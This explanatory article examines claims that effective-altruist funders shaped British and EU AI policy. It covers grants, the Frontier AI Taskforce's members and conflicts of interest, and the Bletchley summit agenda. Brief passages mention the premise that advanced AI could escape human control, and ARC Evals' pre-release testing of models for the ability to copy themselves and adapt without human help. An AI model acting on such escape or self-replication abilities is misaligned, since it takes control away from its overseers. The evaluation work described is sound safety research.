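# Allegations that effective-altruist funders shaped British and EU AI policy

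## What are the allegations, and who are the funders and groups they name?

Since 2022, journalists, campaigners and politicians have alleged that a small circle of rich donors steered British and European artificial intelligence (AI) policy towards a focus on catastrophic risks. Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The allegations centre on two events in late 2023. In November, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed the main terms of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

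Critics say groups funded by this money set the agenda of the Bletchley summit, so that ministers discussed hypothetical disasters instead of harms that people already suffer. They say people from the same network filled the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that helped prepare the summit and later became the AI Safety Institute, and so focused British policy as a whole on "frontier" risk. They also accuse the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, of using its wealth to lobby successfully for rules on foundation models in the AI Act.

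Britain and the EU use different terms for AI models. In 2023 the British government used "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Parliament spoke that year of "foundation models", a much wider class of large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The final AI Act calls such models general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and puts extra duties on the providers of the most capable ones, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fits all of these terms. A small model that a university gives away might be a foundation model or a GPAI model, but the British government would not have called it frontier AI.

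### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism (EA) to 2009. That year, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The founders measured charity by the number of lives each dollar saved. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) says the movement grew in the 2010s through its work on malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare.

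Part of the movement then took up longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top moral priority. Longtermists care most about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Simple arithmetic explains the view's appeal. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Counting the people who would otherwise never be born makes the number far larger, and malaria nets then seem a worse use of money. But the result depends on the one-in-a-million estimate, which nobody can measure.

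The case for focusing on AI also depends on the premise that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Many effective altruists accept this premise, and Forlini reports that it has led many to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The case for also funding policy work is partly economic. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, argues that competition leaves safety underfunded because frontier AI companies collect the rewards of faster progress while everyone else bears much of the risk. It picks causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how much difference more money could make. When it began funding AI safety in 2015, the field had few other large donors.

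Open Philanthropy was worried about the dangers of AI but had no settled plan for legislation. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* leaves open whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce or increase catastrophic risks. This fits poorly with the idea that the donor set out to buy one particular law, although a donor that is unsure about a law can still fund people who firmly support it.

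### The donors and where their money went

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traces much of their money to a small circle, most prominently Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt estimates the four have together spent more than $1 billion on the subject and calls the result a top-down movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". The map covers the whole field, which is mostly American, and the British and European part is much smaller.

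GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that once partnered with Moskovitz, notes that he co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts their total giving at more than $5 billion, much of it for causes unrelated to AI, such as global health. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Open Philanthropy has done most of the work of finding and recommending grants.

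Two British groups matter most here. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank on extreme risks whose work includes helping to place experts in government. Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million for CLTR over three years and offered to match up to £3 million more that it raised elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, does research and trains people for careers in AI governance. Good Ventures lists a $3 million grant to GovAI, apparently from May 2023. Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million in 2024 and four more grants totalling $4.4 million in November 2024 and February 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million. These grants come to $12.7 million, of which about $9.7 million arrived after the Bletchley summit and cannot have shaped it. GovAI also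 had earlier support, including a grant in December 2021.

Such figures have become harder to check. Coefficient Giving announced in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that each of its funds would show its own featured grants, replacing a single central database.

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa. He holds part of his fortune in cryptocurrency and has sometimes used it to make donations. Fortune (2020) found that he had given 350 ether and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $750,000 in total, to Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. His investment company also owned just under 9% of Faculty. He has the most direct connection to Brussels of the four donors. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography, says he served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. He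 also co-founded FLI and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Groups apply, a changing panel of independent assessors recommends how much each should receive, and donors provide the money. The assessors use Tallinn's priorities as a guide but may depart from them. The sums below are totals of SFF's published recommendations from 2019 to 2026 for the four groups that appear most often in the British and EU allegations. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance. Jed McCaleb is another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and the "SFF account" is a pool that began with Tallinn's money.

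| Group | From Tallinn | From others, through SFF | Further sums, if the group raises matching money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | $4,905,000 | FLI $769,000; Moskovitz $3,000 | $688,000 |
| GovAI | $1,577,000 | McCaleb $17,000 | $970,000 |
| The Future Society | $700,000 | FLI $365,000; Moskovitz $277,000; SFF account $37,000; McCaleb $30,000 | $150,000 |
| FLI | $377,000 | SFF account $253,000; McCaleb $10,000 | none |

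Tallinn had given CLTR $2.8 million by mid-2022, well over a year before the Bletchley summit. SFF listed CLTR under its company name, Alpenglow, until 2022. In 2021 Tallinn also gave $171,000 to support the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British MPs and peers.

The other recipients on the list do not share a single doctrine. In 2023 and 2024 they included AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms of large platforms ($178,000), the British law-reform charity JUSTICE ($258,000) and Foxglove, which takes technology companies to court ($5,000). These groups work on harms that people suffer now, so a grant from Tallinn is weak evidence on its own that the recipient worries about extinction.

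FLI had only modest support from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy gave it between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020 and lists no later grants; EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts the total at $1.9 million. SFF's recommendations to FLI also stop in 2020. In 2021 Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a gift that InfluenceWatch, a conservative monitoring site, values at $665.8 million. That money now funds FLI. In 2024 FLI took in $85,000 from individual and new donors and spent $17 million, according to an earlier version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. The current version puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, more than half of it grants to other charities. FLI is thus a funder as well as a lobby group, and the $769,000 for CLTR and $365,000 for The Future Society in the table, both from late 2023, very probably came from Buterin's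 gift. Tallinn has a say in FLI's decisions as one of its five directors. According to the institute, Buterin has no say in them.

Bankman-Fried built his fortune on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the exchange collapsed. A New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. His funding had stopped a year earlier, although groups that received some may still have been spending it. His place in the allegations damages the movement's reputation more than it helps explain any policy.

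### Who accepts the label

Critics tend to oversimplify by calling all of these people and groups effective altruists. Bankman-Fried proudly called himself one, and Scribner describes him as the movement's standard bearer before his conviction. Tallinn spoke at EA's 2018 San Francisco conference as a longtime adherent. Open Philanthropy once had a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support", which set the size of a $450,000 grant to GovAI. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $23.2 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's organising charity. But the phrase "effective altruism" does not appear in the two essays announcing Open Philanthropy's new name.

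In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. That is fair as a statement about formal ties, and FLI's main donor is neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn. It is less convincing as a claim that FLI has little in common with the movement, since Tallinn sits on its board and it was founded out of concern about the same risks. CLTR and GovAI are harder to classify. The Centre for Effective Altruism passed on CLTR's SFF money in 2021 and 2022, as well as a $591,000 grant to GovAI from SFF's second round of 2021. Young non-profits often receive grants through a larger charity, so the arrangement suggests shared professional circles more than shared beliefs.

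### What "influence" means

Even a complete list of grants would leave the main question open, because people who allege "influence" may be making any of four claims:

- A donor gave money to a group.
- The group, or someone from it, gained a government post or access to officials.
- The government adopted a position that the group held.
- The government would not have adopted that position otherwise.

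Grant databases can prove the claim about money, and staff lists and meeting records can often prove the claim about access. Readers can check the claim about adoption by comparing a group's papers with the text of a law or summit declaration. The most important claim is about what would have happened otherwise, and no document can prove it directly.

Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* records a grant of $636,000 in November 2024 to the former prime minister's policy organisation for papers, round tables and policy briefings. If a British minister read one of the papers, met its author and announced the policy it recommended, the money, the access and the adoption would all be on record, but they would not show that the grant had influenced the decision. The institute was advising governments on AI before the grant, and a former prime minister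 hardly needs a Californian foundation's help to get a meeting in Whitehall. The minister might have heard the same advice without the grant or from somebody else, or might already have wanted the policy and cited the paper to support it.

Access can also attract money. A funder that wants its grants to make a difference has good reason to pick groups that officials already listen to, so money and access will occur together even where the money did not buy the access. A voter can still object to a billionaire paying for access to ministers, even if the ministers would have acted no differently. But anyone who says that the money changed policy has to show what officials intended before the group reached them, who else was pressing them at the time, and whether their plans changed afterwards.

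## What did the press allege about the Bletchley summit, and do the details hold up?

On 14 September 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Van Heezik (2023) writes in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article for the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, that Clarke found that a movement warning of extinction by AI had influenced Sunak, who was then prime minister.

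Van Heezik also argues that existential risk reached the government's agenda through Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In April 2023 Hogarth warned in the Financial Times that "God-like AI" could bring about the destruction of the human race, and in June the government made him chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth clearly held the view before he got the job, but Sunak had announced the summit earlier that June, before Hogarth started, so the appointment cannot explain the decision to hold it. Van Heezik is also careless with some details, listing Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as members of the EA movement and calling Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, a Finn. The article stops short of alleging a conspiracy, reasoning that the billionaires involved compete with one another.

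In October 2023 The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy, data and disinformation, published a more detailed attack. It profiled Paul Christiano, Matt Clifford, Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger, who were all connected with the Taskforce, and blamed the summit's focus on far-off risks on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Byline Times published a version for a wider audience, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which dropped some of the material and added new claims about Christiano.

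These publications are on the British left, but the charge also appealed to libertarians. In December, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It named Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, and argued that the subcultures behind the fear of AI would have stayed obscure without such donors' money.

The Citizens mixed two charges that need separate evidence. It accused Christiano and Krueger of close ties to EA. Its case against Clifford and Bengio concerned Google, its AI company DeepMind and other technology businesses, and it called neither of them an effective altruist. Christiano faced both charges because he used to work at OpenAI.

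### Who was on the Taskforce

The Citizens described the four people it covered as members of the Taskforce, but three sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and the fourth had a temporary research role. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the Taskforce as a team of civil servants and researchers supported by an external board. The table shows the main people the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed in its first progress report of 7 September.

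| Person | Role | Background | Profiled by The Citizens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor | No |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Technology investor; the prime minister's joint representative for the summit | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | AI researcher in Montreal | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | AI safety researcher, formerly at OpenAI | Yes |
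| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Deputy national security adviser | No |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | No |
| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Chief scientific adviser for national security | No |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | Family doctor; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | No |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Machine-learning researcher at Oxford | No |
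| David Krueger | Helping to plan research before the summit | Machine-learning researcher at Cambridge | Yes |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Civil servant from Downing Street | No |

The Citizens left out four of the seven board members, three of them national security officials. It also left out Gal, who held a more senior research post than Krueger. Readers who saw only the four profiles would have thought that technology companies and effective altruists supplied nearly all of the Taskforce's advice.

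A fuller search would also have found evidence for The Citizens' case. The Taskforce's researchers included people who had worked at the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, two American non-profits concerned with extreme risks from AI. Both organisations became partners of the Taskforce. It had 11 partners by 30 October, when it published its second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). One was Apollo Research, which was helping it study how humans might lose control of AI systems. These lists are better evidence of the Taskforce's professional network than Clifford's or Bengio's business history. But they also include Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders came to help test models for social effects.

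At a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September, Baroness Harding had already told Hogarth that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hogarth replied that he was only 11 weeks into the job and would announce more members. He said Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients, and that the Taskforce was dealing with national security first because mistakes there could cause large-scale harm. In October the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing AI models for social harms, to work on its research. It also recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI.

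### Paul Christiano

Christiano has the best-documented ties to EA of the four. He works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The Citizens points to his writing on the movement's websites and to his work as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer. He was then living with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. As evidence, The Citizens links to Open Philanthropy's own page on the grant, which has a section disclosing such relationships. The evidence is good, but it concerns a conflict of interest at an American charity six years before the Taskforce existed.

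A more relevant conflict involves the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano co-founded and Karnofsky advised. The Taskforce chose ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, as one of its first partners, so Christiano's own organisation was working with the body he advised as a board member. The Taskforce also had a technical reason to choose ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before their release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Few groups in 2023 had comparable experience. Even so, the government needed to keep Christiano out of any decision about ARC, and neither The Citizens nor Byline Times established whether it did.

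The Citizens' account of his ties to OpenAI reverses who would get access to the AI models. It wrote that the Taskforce would work closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which would "get" early or priority access to models. According to the UK government's June press release on the appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the companies had agreed to give the Taskforce access to their models so that it could test them. The arrangement still required officials to cooperate closely with the companies.

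Byline Times added that Christiano was a director of Ought, a non-profit that received $5 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022. It cited a commentator who argued that anyone with FTX money should return it. That may be a fair criticism of Ought, but it has little to do with advice to the British government a year later. Byline Times also asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce, whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. This was the most useful question about him, but the department did not answer it.

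### David Krueger and the $2.3 million

The Citizens described Krueger as a very prominent figure in the EA movement and listed five grants to him:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| SFF | $880,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 |
| EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 |
| Total | $2,340,000 |

The Citizens said that Krueger "has received significant funding". Byline Times turned this into the stronger claim that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million. The sum is right, and 91% of it came from Open Philanthropy and SFF, the main channels for Moskovitz's and Tallinn's giving.

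Neither publication gives evidence that the money went to Krueger himself, which is how most readers would understand "personally received". The Citizens gives no date or purpose for any of the five grants, and does not name the organisation that held the money. It is unverified whether each grant went to Krueger, his laboratory or a university.

A personal payment of this size would be unusual. Krueger led a research group at Cambridge, and research groups need money for doctoral students, staff and computing. Universities normally hold such grants and pay the group's expenses from them. If Cambridge held a $1 million grant and spent it on three researchers over several years, Krueger's group would grow and publish more, but he would not receive the money himself. The $10,000 grant is small enough to have been a payment to an individual, but the larger ones look much more like research funding.

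A personal payment of $2.3 million would be a more serious conflict of interest than research funding of the same amount. Research funding still creates some dependence, because an academic who hopes for another grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the funder. The Citizens could fairly have asked whether Krueger had declared this funding to the department. Byline Times went beyond the evidence when it presented the total as money he had personally received.

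The other claims about Krueger are less dramatic, but they describe real links to EA. He had advised people interested in AI alignment as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to the movement. He had also helped arrange a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Mila, the Montreal research institute where he studied under Bengio. The Citizens asked why the government had made him "core" to the Taskforce and to British policymaking, but his job was to help plan the Taskforce's research before the summit. That research programme could still have shaped what ministers saw at Bletchley.

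### Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in people who want to start technology businesses, and took a sabbatical from it to work on the summit. The Citizens reported that Entrepreneur First raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two co-founders of DeepMind. Both had also invested in 2017. These investments were worth reporting because they gave Clifford a business relationship with the head of a company whose models the Taskforce was going to test.

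The Citizens then described Clifford as "deep in Google money". This does not follow, because the investors it named were Hassabis and Suleyman, not Google, which owns DeepMind. Much of the rest of the profile is about other people. It covers a failed legal claim over DeepMind's use of health data, Hassabis's attendance at a meeting of the government's pandemic advisers, and the part that Dominic Cummings, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser, played in creating the research agency ARIA, which Clifford chaired.

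Clifford did have a connection to an EA-funded group, at least later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, lists a relative who was a research scholar at GovAI and had been seconded to the department. It gives no dates for the GovAI job, so it doesn't show that the connection existed in 2023. Clifford's ties to AI companies continued to draw complaints. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later objected to his plan to remain chair of ARIA while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

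Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Citizens acknowledged his credentials but asked why Google's support for Mila, which he founded, had not raised concerns. The grants it lists come to $10 million: $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020, and $1.5 million in 2022. The money went to an institute with many researchers, and Byline Times conceded that the grants might reflect a wider decline in public research funding.

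The Citizens, but not Byline Times, also tried to connect Bengio to British government contracts. He had co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought for $230 million in 2020, and he stayed on as an adviser. ServiceNow supplied several public bodies, and in October 2023 the Crown Prosecution Service spent £9 million with DXC, a ServiceNow partner. The Taskforce had no part in these dealings, and The Citizens did not claim that Bengio had influenced any of the contracts.

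The fact about Bengio most relevant to the EA charge is Open Philanthropy's $2.4 million grant to Mila, which appears in Krueger's profile. The Citizens did not mention the grant when discussing Bengio. It was about a quarter of the Google total, and it does not show that donors gave Bengio his opinions. Van Heezik counts him among the scientists who had built the technology and began to warn about it only in 2023.

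### The conflict-of-interest rules

The Citizens asked whether the rules for Hogarth also covered other appointees. The Frontier AI Taskforce had already said in September that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and that the usual restrictions on later jobs would apply when people left. Byline Times quoted this promise and asked DSIT what it meant in practice, but got no reply to that question or to its general request for comment. Byline Times included no response from Christiano, Krueger, Clifford or Bengio, and did not say whether it had approached them.

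Under the code that DSIT applies, appointees must declare private interests that might conflict, or appear to conflict, with their public duties. These include non-financial interests and those of close relatives. The code does not exclude people who have such interests, but the department can ask them to sell shares or stay out of particular decisions. The links The Citizens found were therefore not breaches in themselves. Someone would have had to hide an interest or ignore a restriction, and The Citizens presented no evidence of either.

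The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had the largest known conflict of interest, but The Citizens did not profile him. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four of his investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Anthropic was one of the three companies that had promised the Taskforce access to their models. Two of the donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic and were among its early backers.

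Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so that he could not profit from any rise after he became chair. He kept his stake in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. He also promised to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest and not to share inside information with outside businesses. He remained a partner at his investment firm, Plural, but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the Taskforce's scope.

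The public learned these details slowly. The June press release said only that the agreement included selling holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. At the September hearing, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, and that giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job had been "reasonably expensive". The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, then wrote to the department for more information. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement setting out the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, which suggests that some were unfinished four months after Hogarth's appointment and two weeks before the summit.

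Several of the people involved had links to Faculty, a company that became a partner of the Taskforce in October 2023. Hogarth had owned shares in Faculty and sold them, although the department considered the company outside the Taskforce's scope. Clifford also owned shares, which he agreed to sell when he took another government job in January 2025. The declaration does not show when he bought them. Tallinn's investment company had been a shareholder too. These links don't prove that anyone chose Faculty for improper reasons, and the company had worked for the government long before the Taskforce existed. But Faculty would have been a stronger example of overlapping interests than any The Citizens printed.

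### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) names the coordinators as Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Computer Weekly reported that other signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, Liberty and the Open Data Institute.

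The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". In the full text, which the TUC published, they called civil society's involvement "selective and limited" and objected to a closed event that concentrated on remote risks. They wanted the government to deal with the threats AI already posed and give the people affected a proper say. They mainly criticised companies, accusing a few corporations of trying to shape the rules, and did not blame Tallinn, Moskovitz or the EA movement.

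Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Clifford announced a limit of 100 attendees because the venue was small. That doesn't explain how the government chose whom to invite. Sunak defended the choice of subject, saying that existential risk was not something people should lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences would be so serious that governments needed a shared understanding of it.

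Some civil society groups did attend the summit. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them* describes a separate letter from 11 organisations that attended and still thought the summit had neglected discrimination, job losses and exploitation. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, found a wide range of expert views among the guests. The Taskforce also planned first-day demonstrations of societal harm, as well as misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The signatories' phrase, "selective and limited", is therefore more accurate than van Heezik's description of them as people who had been refused entry to a ball.

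The 11 organisations were better placed than most critics to judge the discussions because they had attended them. One of them was the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told Scientific American that a narrow focus on long-term safety might distract governments from the ways AI was already affecting people's rights. Many of those who signed that letter also thought the AI industry had too much influence over the summit.

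## Why did the British government put frontier risk at the centre?

The Bletchley agenda that civil society groups criticised was a choice the government had made over about six months. In March 2023 ministers were promising light regulation and wanted Britain to develop its own large AI models. By September they were organising a summit on the dangers that hostile people would misuse the most advanced models and that humans would lose control of them.

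### From the white paper to the Taskforce

On 29 March 2023, UK ministers presented Parliament with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy). They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to the uses of AI in their own sectors. They planned no new law at first, because they thought early legislation would burden businesses. They also proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including unlikely but very damaging ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). The government had therefore accepted some responsibility for existential risk before it appointed Hogarth or the Taskforce's advisory board, though it gave the subject a minor place.

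Catastrophic risk from AI was already in British policy in 2021. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point to that year's National AI Strategy, which was mostly about matters such as bias and jobs but ended by proposing future work on catastrophic dangers. They wrote their history for GovAI, one of the groups that critics accuse of influence, so they have a stake in the dispute.

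The Taskforce also began with a different purpose. Ministers first announced it as part of a review of foreign and security policy, according to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities*. In April they gave it £100 million to accelerate Britain's capability in foundation models, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The law firm Akin Gump's briefing *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) took this to mean British models that could rival ChatGPT. Ministers did promise that the models would be safe and reliable, mainly so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them. Pieters (2023) concluded that the main motive appeared to be economic growth, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's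 discussion site.

### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement from the same day, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak told them that Britain was well placed to lead international talks on safeguards. The statement does not mention a summit.

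TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared the technology with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to promise that the government could test their latest models before release.

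The dates in this account do not quite match. The declaration can only be the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority". The Center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The three executives may have signed in advance, and Sunak's staff may have known about it. Or TIME's sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two events.

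Ritchie and colleagues, relying on a 2024 Politico article, give the executives a larger part. They write that the three men discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Both accounts could be true if Sunak raised the risks and the executives encouraged a plan he already had. But if he came to the meeting with an invitation for November, the executives did not give him the idea that day. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, although it wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI.

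The companies had earlier chances to influence Downing Street. *The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the New Statesman, draws on interviews with dozens of officials, advisers and politicians, most of them anonymous. Dunn reports that Henry de Zoete, who joined Downing Street in 2022, told the head of the civil service about a warning that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had given the White House. The executives had said that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023, Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's voice.

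Sunak announced the summit in early June. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about the most extreme risks, and that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Later that month he put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce, which then turned towards safety.

### The agenda and the declaration

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

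- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for international cooperation on frontier safety
- safety measures for individual organisations to take
- areas for joint research, including tests of what models can do
- examples of how safe AI could do good around the world

These objectives made frontier AI the subject but did not specify which of its risks mattered most. Three weeks later, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the main discussion to loss of control and misuse, such as help with biological or cyber-attacks. Ministers wrote that they did not want to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but they thought existing international bodies and national policies could deal with these better.

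The agenda widened again before the summit began. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) that nearer-term risks seemed to have entered the discussion late. The programme supports her account. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) begin with a roundtable on misuse, but another roundtable on the first day covered frontier AI's effects on society, including elections and bias. A government discussion paper on risks, published in late October, also covered bias, disruption to jobs, misuse and loss of control. In its later response to the white paper consultation, the UK government credited its risk reports to DSIT and the Government Office for Science.

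On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The table compares how the declaration and the government's September plan treated the main harms.

| Harm | Summit introduction, 25 September | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber-attacks | Main subject | A special concern |
| Loss of human control | Main subject | Included |
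| Human extinction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but "catastrophic" harm is |
| False or deceptive content | Left to other forums | Included, partly as a frontier risk |
| Bias | Left to other forums | Included as a general concern |
| Privacy | Not mentioned | Included as a general concern |
| Job losses | Left to other forums | Not mentioned |
| Copyright | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The declaration gave present harms less weight than frontier risks. The signatories agreed that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention and welcomed other bodies' work on them, but they promised to "intensify and sustain" cooperation only on the risks of frontier AI. The TUC had wanted workers at the centre of the summit, but the declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas where people already use AI. The negotiators also softened the description of frontier systems' capabilities from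 "potentially dangerous", in a draft that Fortune (2023) reported in October, to "potentially harmful" in the final text.

Ministers still declined to legislate. A week before the summit, Sunak said AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI bill for the next session of Parliament, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The changes since March were in what ministers talked about and what the Taskforce did with its £100 million.

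### The shock of ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings

British policy shifted soon after the warnings, and other governments acted at about the same time, as one would expect if alarm about the technology caused the change. The G7 countries discussed AI safety in May, the European Parliament added rules on general-purpose models to its draft of the AI Act in June, and President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests in October. Sunak's reference to the "pioneers of AI" also suggests that he took the warnings seriously, although a politician who wanted a summit for other reasons would have quoted them too.

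The warnings that followed ChatGPT's release explain the government's focus on frontier risk better than the release alone. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four months later ministers still thought it too early to regulate foundation models. Around the time of the white paper, FLI called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The extinction statement is a weaker explanation because it came out after Sunak's meeting with the three executives.

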